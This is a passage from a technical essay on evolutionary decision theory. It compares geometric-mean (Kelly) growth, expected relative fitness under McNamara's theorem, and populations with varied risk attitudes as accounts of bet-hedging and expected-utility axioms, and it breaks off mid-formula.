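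In a 2026 essay on an online forum, one writer argued that growth-rate maximisers violate independence because they use one utility function when gains multiply and another when gains add. The writer took independence to forbid such dependence on context and concluded that we should abandon expected-utility theory, adding that these agents avoid exploitation by sticking to a plan made at the start. A commenter replied that growth-rate maximisers have one fixed aim, the highest expected logarithm of final wealth, and that only the best way of pursuing it changes.

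The reply works for small bets. Someone with 1,000 units of money and logarithmic utility would risk up to 9.90 for an even chance of winning 10, nearly the same as the 10 that someone with linear utility would risk. When the stakes are large, the two differ substantially. For an even chance of winning 1,000, the person with logarithmic utility would risk up to 500, whereas the person with linear utility would risk up to the whole 1,000.

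An agent that switched to linear utility for large additive bets would rank the same lotteries over final wealth differently in different settings, so no single utility function over final wealth could describe it. The earlier assumption that such a lottery contains everything that matters to the agent would be false. The lottery would leave out the setting, just as a lottery over one animal's offspring leaves out whether its relatives share the risk. The agent would still satisfy independence, which concerns mixing two lotteries with a third, because its preferences obey that axiom within each setting. The essay therefore identified a real dependence on context but wrongly attributed it to a failure of independence.

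Some evidence suggests that people switch between utility functions. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which subjects' choices fitted roughly logarithmic utility when gains multiplied and roughly linear utility when they added. If subjects had cared only about the logarithm of their total wealth, their choices between bets that were small compared with that wealth should have fitted nearly linear utility in both conditions.

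### Samuelson's objection

Leo Breiman justified the Kelly rule mathematically by proving two results, which Tal and Tran summarise. With probability one, the ratio of a Kelly bettor's wealth to that of someone with an essentially different strategy grows without limit. The rule also minimises the expected time to reach a very large sum.

Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, objected to inferring from such results that the Kelly rule maximises expected utility, even approximately, for someone whose utility is not logarithmic. People had inferred this because the Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer if play lasts long enough. In Samuelson's counterexample, utility is a power of wealth. The expected utility of the final sum is then the single-round value raised to the power of the number of rounds, so the best policy is the same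 for every horizon and never approaches Kelly's.

The running example shows how large the difference can be. If utility is the final size of the lineage, everyone should take the risk, however many generations pass. After ten generations, the expected size of the evenly split lineage is only 87 times its starting size, against 1,878 times for the all-risky one. This gap keeps widening even though the all-risky lineage will almost certainly fall behind. If utility is minus one divided by the final size, a very cautious attitude, only 22% should take the risk, so the Kelly share of one half is wrong for both agents in every generation.

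In his 1979 article *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, Samuelson conceded that a Kelly bettor would almost certainly beat him in the long run, but he still preferred to act on his own taste for risk.

In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) accepts Samuelson's points but defends the Kelly rule as a practical tool. In a simulation of 700 favourable bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake, the typical Kelly bettor turned 1,000 into about 17,000, while the typical bettor who staked half as much ended with about 8,000. But 13% of the Kelly runs failed to finish ahead, compared with about 5% of the half-stake runs, and the worst Kelly run ended with 18. Ziemba also cites Harry Markowitz, who accepted that the Kelly portfolio does better in the long run, but not that an investor with a finite life should therefore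 choose it.

This seems to settle the matter in Samuelson's favour for investors, who bring their own attitudes to risk. A lineage, however, has no prior taste for risk that the logarithm could misrepresent. The biological question is which types will be common after many generations, and a proof that one type will almost certainly dominate answers it. *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (Sinn 2003) offers such a proof. If one population follows expected logarithmic utility and another follows any other preference, the second population's share of the total will almost certainly approach zero, though its numbers need not fall.

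Samuelson's point still limits how the logarithm can be interpreted. The score is an expected utility over one generation's growth factor, but the logarithm is not chosen for maximising the expected value of any final quantity. Ziemba reports a related objection by Samuelson and Robert Merton, that the limit of expected utility over ever longer horizons is not an expected utility. In response, David Luenberger defined preferences over infinite sequences of wealth. In the simplest case these preferences lead to the expected logarithm, but Ziemba accepts that the underlying criterion is what happens almost surely, not an average over outcomes.

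### Extinction and the continuity axiom

A growth factor of zero has a logarithm of minus infinity, which breaks the continuity axiom. A growth factor of 4 is better than a factor of 1, which is better than extinction, so continuity requires some mixture of 4 and extinction to be as good as 1. But any mixture with a chance of extinction has an expected log growth of minus infinity, even if the chance is one in a billion. A lineage with this utility function would refuse even that chance for any finite increase in growth.

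Independence also fails. Expected log growth ranks a growth factor of 4 above a growth factor of 1, but if we mix each with an even chance of extinction, both mixtures score minus infinity and so rank equally.

Bergstrom's squirrels illustrate the problem. A lineage that always stores only enough food for a short winter has an expected log growth of minus infinity, because no member survives a long one. That value would be the same if long winters came once in a million years instead of once in ten, although the lineage would then last about 100,000 times as long on average.

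This harsh verdict is correct over an unlimited horizon. A lineage with the same positive chance of extinction in every generation will eventually die out, however much it has grown. A defender of log growth can therefore limit the theory to policies whose growth factors are always above zero. Every policy in the running example qualifies, since the worst factor is 1/4. A policy in the squirrels' case qualifies if it assigns any positive probability to storing a lot.

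This restriction works only for an idealised, very large lineage. In a real lineage, there is always some chance that no animal reproduces. In one model in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, a population of S individuals that average l offspring each has probability e^(−lS) of dying out in the next generation. In a bad year with l = 1/4, that is about 8% for ten individuals and less than one in 10¹⁰⁸ for a thousand. Because this probability is never zero, every policy would score minus infinity if we used actual growth factors instead of averages. The logarithm is therefore a good approximation for large lineages but useless for the smallest ones.

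### Finite horizons and small populations

When two policies are similar, it can also take a very long time before the lineage with the higher growth rate is very likely to be ahead. The evenly split lineage has a growth rate of 1.25, for example, while one in which 60% take the risk has a rate of about 1.24. If they start at the same size, the even split has only a 62% chance of being ahead after ten generations and about 76% after a hundred. It takes roughly 750 generations for the chance to reach 95%.

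Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, warns that risk-prone types may do better for hundreds or even thousands of generations where very bad years are rare. Investors face the same difficulty. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the logarithmic strategy may take a very long time to pull ahead in risky ventures, but only a moderate number of plays when risk is low.

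Tal and Tran look for a policy that works for any horizon by treating evolution as a contest between two lineages. A lineage wins if it is larger than its rival at the end and has not fallen below an extinction threshold. They show that the best policy depends on the rival and the horizon. For example, if each year has a 60% chance of being good, the Kelly share of risk-takers is two thirds, but a lineage with 70% risk-takers will be slightly larger than one with the Kelly share after one generation 60% of the time. To keep such small differences from deciding the contest, they randomise the starting sizes, with the same average for both lineages. Kelly's policy is then the only pure strategy that is a best reply to itself, for every horizon and for low extinction risks.

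This is a good defence of the policy, but it changes what counts as success. The probability of winning is also an expected utility, with utility 1 for winning and 0 for losing, but it depends on the rival's size as well as the lineage's own growth.

Small populations raise a more serious problem, because the policy itself may change. *What can Invasion Analyses Tell us about Evolution under Stochasticity* (Proulx and Day, 2001) models finite populations of animals, such as coral reef fish, that compete for a limited number of sites. When there are few sites, a rare gene's chance of taking over the whole population is a better guide to evolutionary success than the geometric mean. As the number of sites grows, the geometric mean's predictions become correct.

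Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024), in *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, found that bet-hedging can be harmful in small populations and beneficial in larger ones. They found this reversal for both cautious and diversifying policies, including when they used realistic figures for a poppy whose seeds germinate at different times and a bacterium that can survive antibiotics by lying dormant.

More variable growth may even improve the chance of survival. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* reports simulations of populations of 100 with a long-run growth rate of 0.95, so all were heading for extinction. Those with more variable growth were more likely to be alive after 100 generations, since a run of good years could delay extinction. In another case, members divided their offspring between a safe habitat and a risky one. The geometric mean was highest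 with about 85% in the risky habitat, but the best share for survival depended on the number of generations considered.

One can keep expected utility in all these cases by choosing a different outcome, such as survival to generation 100 or takeover of the population, because maximising the probability of an event is always a form of expected-utility maximisation. But then the utility function is no longer the logarithm, and it depends on the population and the horizon. *On geometric mean fitness* similarly argues that no single measure of fitness is right for every model. It counts a measure as justified if the type that scores highest on it can resist invasion by mutants. The geometric mean meets this criterion in the large-population models where biologists use it.

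### Whether a lineage can be an agent

Grafen accepts that the successful genotype maximises the geometric mean, but denies that this makes the genotype an agent. A genotype here means all the individuals that share it, and that group makes no decisions. Biologists recognise design in the individual animal or plant and do not look for it in the group.

Grafen supports this with an example in which wet and dry years are equally likely. Mothers can produce two kinds of offspring, one that survives only wet years and one that survives only dry years. In one lineage, every mother produces equal numbers of both. In another, each mother tosses a coin and produces only one kind. Half of each mother's offspring survive in the first lineage, while all or none of them survive in the second. Both lineages grow at the same rate because half of all offspring survive either way. The second lineage is fully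 hedged even though none of its mothers is, so hedging cannot be explained as each mother's attempt to reduce her own risk.

Defenders of the lineage view can reply that expected-utility theory does not require a deliberating mind. As Okasha explains, orthodox theorists take a utility function to represent preferences, not to cause them. If the ranking of policies by long-run growth satisfies the axioms, the theorem applies to it, whatever produced the ranking.

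The reply succeeds, but it makes the claim much weaker. A lineage carries only one policy, so it never chooses between policies. The ranking comes from comparing lineages that carry different policies, and calling it the lineage's preference just summarises which of them would grow fastest. We can use this summary to predict the winner, but it gives no member of the lineage a reason to gamble.

In Bernoulli's example, which Stearns retells, a St Petersburg merchant expects goods worth 10,000 roubles by sea, at a time of year when five ships in a hundred are lost. Insurance costs 800 roubles. By the geometric-mean rule, he should buy it if his other wealth is less than about 5,043 roubles. The merchant owns the wealth, makes the choice and bears the result, so maximising the expected logarithm of his wealth can be his own aim. In a bet-hedging lineage, by contrast, individuals act but the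 growth factor belongs to the group. To make the individual the agent again, Grafen measures its success by its number of offspring relative to the rest of the population.

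## The individual as the agent: expected relative fitness

An animal's relative fitness is its number of offspring divided by the population average in the same environment. An animal with 4 offspring in a year when the average is 2.5 has a relative fitness of 1.6. Grafen argues that natural selection produces individuals that act as if they were maximising the expected value of this ratio. Curry (2001), in *Decision making under uncertainty and the evolution of interdependent preferences*, defends the same idea in economic terms. Both build on a theorem that McNamara published in 1995. If Grafen and Curry are right, a bet-hedging animal is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose utility is its relative fitness.

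Grafen divides by the average because all members of a species together make a fixed total contribution to the distant future, so each can gain only a share of it. One offspring added to a population of ten is a 10% share. A thousand offspring added to a population of a million are a 0.1% share, so they add far less to the parent's long-run number of descendants.

Dividing by the population average distinguishes between gambles that give an animal the same odds over its own number of offspring. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether everyone has 9 offspring or 1. An animal that joins in always has the average number, so its relative fitness is always 1. An animal that tosses its own coin instead matches the others half the time. A quarter of the time it has 9 offspring when they have 1, and a quarter of the time it has 1 when they have 9. Its expected relative fitness is (1 + 1 + 9 +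 1/9)/4, or about 2.78.

### The running example as a game

In the evenly split population of the running example, the average is 2.5 in a good year and 0.625 in a bad one. The expected relative fitness of an individual that takes the risk is

½ × 4/2.5 + ½ × 0.25/0.625 = ½ × 1.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 1.

For an individual that plays safe, it is

½ × 1/2.5 + ½ × 1/0.625 = ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 1.6 = 1.

The two options are equally good here, but at most other population shares they are not.

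| Share taking the risk | Average in a good year | Average in a bad year | Expected relative fitness, risky | Expected relative fitness, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 2.125 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.75 | 0.8125 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 3.25 | 0.4375 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| 100% | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.125 |

Risk-takers do better than average when few others take the risk, but cautious individuals do better when most of the population takes it. Grafen explains this pattern by the chances a population gives mutants to do better than average. If everyone gambles, a bad year cuts the average number of offspring to 1/4, so a mutant that leaves one offspring has four times the average. Mutants can be denied such an advantage only if the population has enough offspring in every kind of year. Offspring add little to an individual's relative fitness in years when the population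 produces many, because each is a small share of the total.

Curry treats the choice as a game in which each individual's payoff is its relative fitness. In a Nash equilibrium, no individual can gain by changing only its own choice. Curry shows that exactly one distribution of choices is an equilibrium, and that natural selection favours this same distribution. In the running example, it is the even split, which also has the highest long-run growth rate.

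Individual and collective optima often differ. Okasha and Paternotte (2014) point out in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* that individuals who each do the best for themselves in a prisoner's dilemma produce a result that is bad for all of them. The two optima coincide in McNamara's model because he assumes that an animal's number of offspring depends only on its own choice and the environment. Other animals' choices affect only the average by which we divide that number.

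### McNamara's theorem

In McNamara's model, as Grafen quotes it, each member of a population chooses an action once a year without knowing the coming environment. The action and the environment s together determine the member's expected number of descendants a year later. A policy P assigns a probability to each action, and r_P(s) is the average output of P in environment s.

McNamara also assumes that the set of possible policies is convex. This means that if one mutation could produce policy P and another policy Q, then each mixture of P and Q could also be produced by some mutation.

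The theorem states that a policy P* has the highest expected log growth of all available policies exactly when

Σ p(s) r_P(s)/r_P*(s) ≤ 1 for every available policy P.

The left side is the expected relative fitness of a rare individual that follows P while everyone else follows P*. An individual that follows P* like the rest has an expected relative fitness of 1. So a policy is best for the lineage exactly when no individual could raise its own expected relative fitness by switching to another.

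One direction of the proof needs only the fact that an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. If the inequality holds, then

Σ p(s) log(r_P(s)/r_P*(s)) ≤ log Σ p(s) r_P(s)/r_P*(s) ≤ log 1 = 0.

The expression on the far left is the expected log growth of P minus that of P*, so P cannot do better than P*.

The other direction needs convexity. Suppose P* is best, and consider a lineage in which a small share t of the members follow P and the rest follow P*. By assumption this mixture is itself an available policy, so it cannot beat P*. Its advantage in expected log growth is

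Σ p(s) log(1 + t(r_P(s)/r_P*(s) − 1)).

When t is small, log(1 + tx) is close to tx, so the advantage is close to t times the amount by which the expected relative fitness of P exceeds 1. If that amount were positive, a small enough t would give a mixture that grows faster than P*, which contradicts the assumption that P* is best.

The proof also shows why a linear quantity can replace a logarithm. Expected relative fitness measures the slope of log growth at P*, or how much the lineage would gain per member moved if it switched a few members to P. Log growth is highest at P*, so the slope towards any available P is zero or negative.

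The same result appears in other fields. In finance, *The numeraire portfolio in semimartingale financial models* (2008) shows that the portfolio with the best relative log growth is also the one for which the expected ratio of any other portfolio's wealth to its own is at most 1. In *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024) use the same two steps to prove the equivalence for bets against a statistical hypothesis. They also prove that the best bet is unique. For lineages, this means that any two best policies must produce the same growth factor in every environment that can occur.

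### Altered probabilities

McNamara's weighted average of outputs, which Okasha compares with non-expected utility theories, is an equivalent form of the criterion. Its weights are altered probabilities. If r̄(s) is the population's average output in environment s, they are

p*(s) = (p(s)/r̄(s)) / Σ p(s′)/r̄(s′), where the sum runs over all environments s′.

An individual that maximised its own expected number of offspring under these altered probabilities would rank its options exactly by their expected relative fitness. Relative to their true probabilities, years in which the population does badly get more weight and years in which it does well get less.

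In the running example, the weights are 0.2 on good years and 0.8 on bad ones for any true chance of a good year between one fifth and four fifths. If 60% of years are good, for instance, two thirds of the lineage should take the risk. The lineage then averages 3 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, and dividing the probability of each kind of year by its average gives 0.6/3 = 0.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The weights don't change because the two options must be worth the same at the best policy, and only these weights make the gamble worth 1, as the safe option is.

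The altered probabilities explain why a lineage should mix when the safe payoff lies between the gamble's harmonic and arithmetic means. If everyone plays safe, the average is the same every year, so the altered probabilities equal the true ones and the gamble is worth its arithmetic mean, 2.125. An individual then does better by gambling if the safe payoff is lower than this. If everyone gambles, the altered probabilities become 1/17 and 16/17, and the gamble is worth its harmonic mean, 8/17, or about 0.47. An individual then does better by playing safe if the safe payoff is higher than this.

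Bergstrom's squirrels, whose only outcomes are life and death, are a harder case for expected utility. When one winter in ten is long, their best policy is to store a lot of food with probability 0.3, so that 67.5% survive a short winter and 15% survive a long one. Surviving a long winter therefore has a relative fitness of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, against about 1.5 for a short one. The altered probability of a long winter is one third. At that probability, storing little gives a 2/3 × 75% = 50% chance of survival, the same as storing a lot, which gives 50% in either kind of winter.

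We can read the weights as part of either the probabilities or the utility. An animal with altered probabilities and a utility equal to its number of offspring makes the same choices as one with true probabilities and a utility equal to its relative fitness. An animal's choices therefore cannot reveal which reading is correct, though an animal with the altered probabilities would be badly wrong about the weather.

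Grafen sees a further advantage in how relative fitness handles information. Haccou and Iwasa showed in 1995 that when individuals have partial information about the coming environment, selection leads each to maximise its expected relative fitness given what it knows. So if we know how the population will do in each kind of year, we can work out what an animal should do after seeing a dark sky without having to plan for the whole lineage across all possible skies.

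### Does an individual's own variance matter?

Expected relative fitness is an average, so an individual that maximises it has no reason to reduce the variance of its own results. Grafen tests this implication on the species whose offspring survive either only wet years or only dry ones, with both kinds of year equally likely. Each mother tosses her own coin to decide whether to put ½ + t or ½ − t of her effort into wet-year offspring. For any t, the share of her effort that survives has mean ½ and variance t². The two lineages compared earlier are the extremes, t = 0 (an even split) and t = ½ (only one kind of offspring).

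If the population as a whole divides its effort equally, half of it survives every year. A mother's expected relative fitness is then 1 for every value of t, and Grafen concludes that selection is neutral between all these policies. If the population instead puts 60% of its effort into wet-year offspring, each of these mothers has an expected relative fitness of

½ × 0.5/0.6 + ½ × 0.5/0.4 ≈ 1.04,

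and her type will spread, again whatever the value of t. Grafen infers that biologists are wrong to attach any significance to the variance of an individual's number of offspring.

The conclusion is right, but equal expected relative fitness is not enough to establish neutrality. In the evenly divided population, a mother who always produces only wet-year offspring also has an expected relative fitness of 1, since she has twice the average number of surviving offspring in wet years and none in dry ones, but her type would die out in the first dry year. Grafen's coin-tossing types are neutral because each type as a whole has the same growth factor in every environment as the mothers who split their effort evenly.

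Research on animals that help relatives to breed gives some support to Grafen's wider point. In *Altruism and natural selection in a variable environment*, Dos Santos (2024) found theoretically that reducing the variance of relatives' absolute reproductive success can either favour or disfavour helping. In data on 15 species of cooperatively breeding birds, helping often increased that variance, and its effect on average success consistently outweighed its effects on variance. These results concern helping rather than bet-hedging, but they are evidence against treating lower variance in offspring number as an advantage in itself.

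Relative fitness also removes a puzzle about self-sacrifice. In 1982, Cooper and Kaplan described randomised policies as a form of altruism, because some members of the lineage seem to do worse than others for the good of the whole. In the running example, safe individuals have 1 offspring on average and gamblers have 2.125. Grafen replies that the apparent losers do equally well in relative terms. A safe individual has 0.4 times the average number of offspring in good years and 1.6 times the average in bad years, and a gambler has the reverse.

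### Indifference at the best policy

The two options are equally good in the evenly split population, so an individual there has no reason to prefer one to the other, or to toss a fair coin instead of a biased one. Maximising its utility is compatible with the mixture that selection favours but does not explain it.

The problem is less severe than with logarithmic utility over own offspring, which leaves the individual indifferent whatever the others do and so cannot identify the best mixture. An individual that maximises expected relative fitness is indifferent only when the population is at the best mixture. If 60% take the risk, gambling has an expected relative fitness of about 0.94 and playing safe about 1.09. If the safe option gives 1.05 offspring, the point of indifference and the best share of gamblers both move from 50% to about 48%.

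It still doesn't explain how the population reaches the even split. If every member noticed that 60% were gambling and chose its best reply, they would all switch to playing safe, and gambling would then score 2.125. Something outside the individual's utility must coordinate them on the even split.

In evolution, selection between lineages keeps the mixture at one half by penalising departures that the individual's utility treats as harmless. Suppose a rare lineage takes the risk with probability 0.7 while everyone else tosses a fair coin. Its growth factors are 3.1 and 0.475, so its average relative fitness is ½ × 1.24 + ½ × 0.76 = 1, the same as everyone else's. But its long-run growth rate is about 1.21, compared with 1.25 for the rest, so its share of the population typically falls by about 3% per generation. Selection has this effect because log growth falls on both sides of the best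 policy, whereas expected relative fitness is flat there.

The nearest idea in Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* is that a population is at a stable equilibrium exactly when every organism does the best it can for itself among the feasible options. Birch distinguishes this from the claims that selection raises a population's mean fitness or stops where that mean is highest. Mean relative fitness could not rise anyway, since it equals 1 by definition. Every member of a bet-hedging population does the best it can for itself, but each would do equally well by always gambling or always playing safe.

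### When mixtures are not available

Grafen describes convexity as an untrue assumption that will often be reasonable to make. It is easiest to accept for a trait that can vary by degrees, such as the share of a plant's seeds that stay dormant. But a species may have no mutation that produces a coin-tossing policy in the required proportion, and then half of McNamara's theorem fails.

Robson's pair of gambles, in which selection favours a stochastically dominated option, is a good test. Suppose the only possible policies are always taking A, the shared gamble on 9 offspring or 1, and always taking B, the private gamble on 8.5 or 1. B is the better policy, with a long-run growth rate of 4.75 against A's 3.

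A rare individual that takes A among B-takers nonetheless has an expected relative fitness of

½ × 9/4.75 + ½ × 1/4.75 = 5/4.75 ≈ 1.05.

An individual that maximised its expected relative fitness would therefore abandon the best available policy. If all its descendants did the same, their share of the population would typically shrink by about 37% per generation.

Redefining outcomes does not remove the violation of stochastic dominance here. In a large population of B-takers the average is 4.75 every year, so dividing by it rescales the outcomes without changing their order. A still dominates B in relative terms, yet selection still favours B.

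If a lineage can mix the two gambles, putting a share x on A, its growth factor is 4.75 + 4.25x in a good year for A and 4.75 − 3.75x in a bad one. Its log growth is highest at x ≈ 0.075, where the factors are about 5.07 and 4.47. Both gambles then have an expected relative fitness of 1. A no longer dominates B, because B's best result is 1.90 times the average (8.5 offspring against 4.47), while A's best is 1.78 times the average (9 against 5.07).

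So the score of 1.05 correctly indicates that pure B can be improved on, but it wrongly suggests that always taking A would successfully invade. The policy that can invade takes A about 7.5% of the time. The gain is very small, as the best mixture grows by a factor of about 4.759 per generation, compared with 4.75 for pure B. Even so, Curry's account of Robson's example depends on this mixture, or one close to it, being available.

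A population that contains both pure types is not equivalent to a lineage that mixes. In the running example, suppose 20% of the animals belong to a lineage that always gambles and the rest to one that always plays safe. The gamblers' share is 50% after a good year and about 6% after a bad one. Their expected share is therefore 28%, which is closer to one half, as the table above suggests. But each year multiplies the ratio of gamblers to safe players by either 4 or 1/4, whatever their current shares. Over many generations the ratio wanders with no tendency to return to an even split, and one type or the other is very rare most of the time.

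Expected relative fitness predicts the expected change in a type's share. Grafen derives this in *Developments of the Price equation and natural selection under uncertainty* from George Price's identity, which links changes in gene frequency to reproductive success. On average over the possible environments, a gene becomes more common in the next generation exactly when its presence in individuals correlates positively with their expected relative number of offspring. The result holds for every kind of risk and without assumptions about mating, as long as parents pass on their genes fairly and there is no selection between gametes.

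A type's expected share can rise even when the type is almost certain to go extinct. In the example Grafen works through there, type A leaves one offspring in ordinary years and none in disastrous ones, while type B leaves k offspring every year. Suppose k is ½, one year in ten is a disaster, and A starts as 1% of the population. A doubles relative to B in every ordinary year, so its expected share rises to about 32% after nine generations, but by then there is a 61% chance that a disaster has wiped it out. After that the expected share also falls towards zero, because A's share cannot exceed 100% in the histories where it survives, and those histories become less and less likely.

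Okasha and Paternotte raise a broader doubt about Grafen's attempt to base individual maximisation on population genetics. Biologists who treat organisms as maximising fitness assume that development does not greatly restrict the available traits, and that genetics does not stop the best trait from spreading. Neither assumption is certain to hold. If only individuals with two different copies of a gene have the best trait, for example, some of their offspring will lack it, so selection cannot spread it to everyone. Okasha and Paternotte object that Grafen's general results hold equally well in worlds where such obstacles are everywhere, so the results cannot show that the obstacles are rare. Convexity is an assumption of the same kind, and only evidence about a particular species and trait can support it.

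### Two descriptions of one model

On Okasha's reading, Robson and Curry do not contradict each other, because Robson defines lotteries over absolute numbers of offspring and Curry over relative numbers. Robson had objected that the probabilities an individual faces do not determine how well its type will do. Okasha replies that the probabilities of each level of relative success do determine this, and that the criterion is then linear in those probabilities, as expected utility requires.

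The reconciliation works when mixtures are available, but Okasha doesn't state that condition. In the two-policy version of Robson's example, an individual that cared about relative fitness would still choose A, although selection would still favour B.

Okasha also doubts that evolution could produce creatures with the utility function Curry describes. An animal's relative success depends on how many offspring everyone else has, which is extremely hard to track and probably impossible for most organisms. To choose well in the running example, an animal would need to know in advance that the population will average 2.5 offspring in a good year and 0.625 in a bad one. Heller and Nehama similarly doubt that prehistoric people knew how the rest of the population was behaving.

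Grafen's claim can survive this objection, since he claims only that organisms act as if they were maximising. A seed that stays dormant with an inherited probability doesn't need to know anything about other seeds. But an inherited rule works only for choices that a lineage has faced many times. An animal that faces new kinds of gamble needs preferences it can apply to them, and then it matters whether the animal can observe relative success.

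Okasha compares the problem with cooperation between relatives. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, selection may favour cooperating with kin even though an individual that cares only about its own payoff would defect. Evolution seems to have made people care about their relatives, which brings individual rationality back into line with what selection favours. Caring about relative fitness would do the same for risky choices, but a parent can see its own children much more easily than it can estimate a population average.

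Okasha expects creatures that can care only about their absolute number of offspring to violate expected-utility theory. But they might instead obey the axioms and hedge too little, as an animal with a fixed utility function over its own offspring would. We should expect violations only if selection can still shape their choices directly. Heller and Nehama propose a different solution, in which individuals differ in their attitudes to risk and so do not need to know what the others are doing.

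## Populations of utility maximisers with different attitudes to risk

Heller and Nehama assume that an individual cannot split its bet, because an option such as a foraging technique may take so long to learn that an animal has time for only one. They also assume that it does not know what the rest of the population is choosing. Individuals with log utility then all make the same choice, and an individual that cares about relative fitness does not know the population average it would need to calculate it.

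Their solution is to let members differ in how much risk they accept. In the running example, suppose half the lineage accepts the gamble on 4 or 1/4, and the other half prefers 1 for certain. The lineage then has a long-run growth rate of 1.25, even though no member tosses a coin to choose or observes the others.

One genotype must produce the whole range of attitudes in every generation. If offspring inherited their parents' attitudes, the bold and the cautious would form separate lineages, and neither lineage would be hedged. The model therefore implies that, within a lineage, a bold parent's offspring are no more likely to be bold than any other parent's.

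### From the harmonic to the arithmetic mean

The safe payoff may change from one generation to the next, so the spread of attitudes has to suit more than one choice. Economists describe an individual's attitude to a gamble by its certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that the individual finds exactly as good. An individual takes the gamble when its certainty equivalent is higher than the safe payoff. A population is therefore optimal if, for every gamble and every safe payoff x, the share of members whose certainty equivalent exceeds x equals the best share of risk-takers. For the gamble on 4 or 1/4, that share is

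x(4.25 − 2x) / (2(4 − x)(x − 0.25))

when x is between about 0.47 and 2.125. It falls from 93% for a safe payoff of 0.5 to 30% for 1.5.

Heller and Nehama prove that certainty equivalents in an optimal population range from the gamble's harmonic mean, for the most cautious member, to its arithmetic mean, for the least cautious. A lineage should mix its choices when the safe payoff lies between these same limits. As the safe payoff falls from the arithmetic mean to the harmonic mean, members switch to the gamble in order from least to most cautious.

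A member whose attitude to risk lies between the boldest and the most cautious should value the gamble as an individual maximising expected relative fitness would if all the bolder members and no others were gambling. It doesn't need to know what the others are doing, because its inborn attitude substitutes for that knowledge.

The exactly optimal attitudes are complicated, but a standard family of utility functions comes close. Relative risk aversion, written ρ, is the usual measure −u″/u′ multiplied by the payoff. An individual whose ρ is the same at every payoff y has the utility function

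u(y) = y^(1−ρ)/(1 − ρ), or log y if ρ = 1.

A utility maximiser with constant relative risk aversion ρ values a gamble at the arithmetic mean of its payoffs if ρ is 0, at the geometric mean if ρ is 1, and at the harmonic mean if ρ is 2. If ρ is spread evenly from 0 to 2, the population has the right extremes, and every member is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

In the running example, exactly half of such a population gambles, which is the best share. If the safe option gives 1.5 offspring, about 28% gamble instead of the ideal 30%, and the lineage loses only about 0.04% of the best growth rate. Individuals with log utility would all play safe, and their lineage would lose almost 6% of that rate.

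### How much growth a simple spread loses

Heller and Nehama tested this on 10.7 million simulated choices between a safe payoff and a gamble with two possible outcomes. For each choice, they drew three numbers uniformly between 0 and 1: the probability of the better outcome, the ratio of the worse outcome to the safe payoff, and the ratio of the safe payoff to the better outcome. They then compared 15 distributions of preferences with the theoretical optimum. The table gives the main results.

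| Population | Share of the best growth rate lost |
|---|---|
| All always play safe | 29.8% |
| All risk-neutral (ρ = 0) | 7.7% |
| All with harmonic utility (ρ = 2) | 7.6% |
| All with log utility (ρ = 1) | 2.1% |
| ρ spread evenly from 0 to 2 | 0.14% |
| ρ from 0 to 2, clustered around 1 | 0.15% |
| ρ from 0 to 2, clustered near both ends | 0.29% |
| ρ from 0 to 2, skewed towards either end | 0.9% |

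In another five populations, individuals valued each gamble at a weighted average of its harmonic and arithmetic means, with weights that differed between individuals. Those preferences violate independence unless all the weight is on one mean, yet these populations lost between 1.0% and 3.5%. So violating independence does not in itself help a lineage to hedge. The even and centrally clustered spreads of ρ also came close to the optimum when Heller and Nehama drew the choices in 30 other ways.

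The 2% advantage compounds, so at the simulated rates a lineage with the even spread would typically be more than seven times as large after 100 generations as one with log utility. Heller and Nehama argue that this makes it plausible that a spread would evolve, whereas the last 0.14% may be too small to justify the extra brainpower that more complicated preferences would need.

However, the last 0.14% compounds too, so after 1,000 generations an exactly optimal lineage would be roughly four times as large as one with the even spread. The even spread can therefore persist only if exact preferences reduce fitness in some other way or if no mutation produces them. Heller and Nehama do not formally model such reductions, and they present this part of the argument as a conjecture.

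They also compare the model with data on people, who may apply to money the attitudes to risk that evolved for offspring. They cite an analysis of life-insurance data in which about 80% of people had a relative risk aversion between 0 and 2. This range fits the model, but the support is weak because attitudes to risk could vary for many reasons unrelated to hedging. The predicted range for money would also be higher if each extra unit of consumption added fewer offspring than the last.

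### What counts as an outcome for these individuals

Heller and Nehama assume that every member of this population is neutral towards independent risk, so an individual cares only about the average number of offspring that its option yields in each environment. Its attitude to risk, ρ, applies to how that average varies between environments. The individuals therefore do not maximise the expected utility of their own number of offspring.

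This matters in Robson's example, where gamble A gives everyone 9 offspring or everyone 1, and gamble B gives each individual 8.5 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. These individuals treat B as a certain 4.75. With ρ spread evenly from 0 to 2, about 93% of them choose B, close to the ideal share of 92.5%. But if outcomes are an individual's own offspring, A stochastically dominates B, and nearly the whole population violates expected-utility theory. The spread of attitudes makes coin-tossing unnecessary, but there is still a need to distinguish shared risks from private ones.

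### The median agent and independence

In the exactly optimal population, some members violate independence even when all the risk is shared and the outcome is an option's average offspring. Heller and Nehama show this for a population in which members keep the same order from bold to cautious for every gamble. Exactly one such ordered population is optimal. Its most and least cautious members maximise expected utility, but the median member does not. The proof uses three lotteries:

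- L gives 3 offspring for certain.
- M gives 1.5 offspring with probability 3/4 and 20 with probability 1/4.
- N gives 10 or 15 offspring with equal chance.

The median agent values M at about 2.54, so it prefers L. A fair-coin mixture of L and N gives 3 offspring half the time, and 10 or 15 a quarter of the time each. The agent values this mixture at about 6.04 and the same mixture of M and N at about 6.19, so it would choose a certain 6.1 over the first mixture but not over the second. Because the agent prefers L to M, independence requires it to prefer the first mixture to the second.

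The reversal comes from the way the agent's standard of comparison moves. A gamble is worth x to the median agent if the average of

(y − x)/(y + x)

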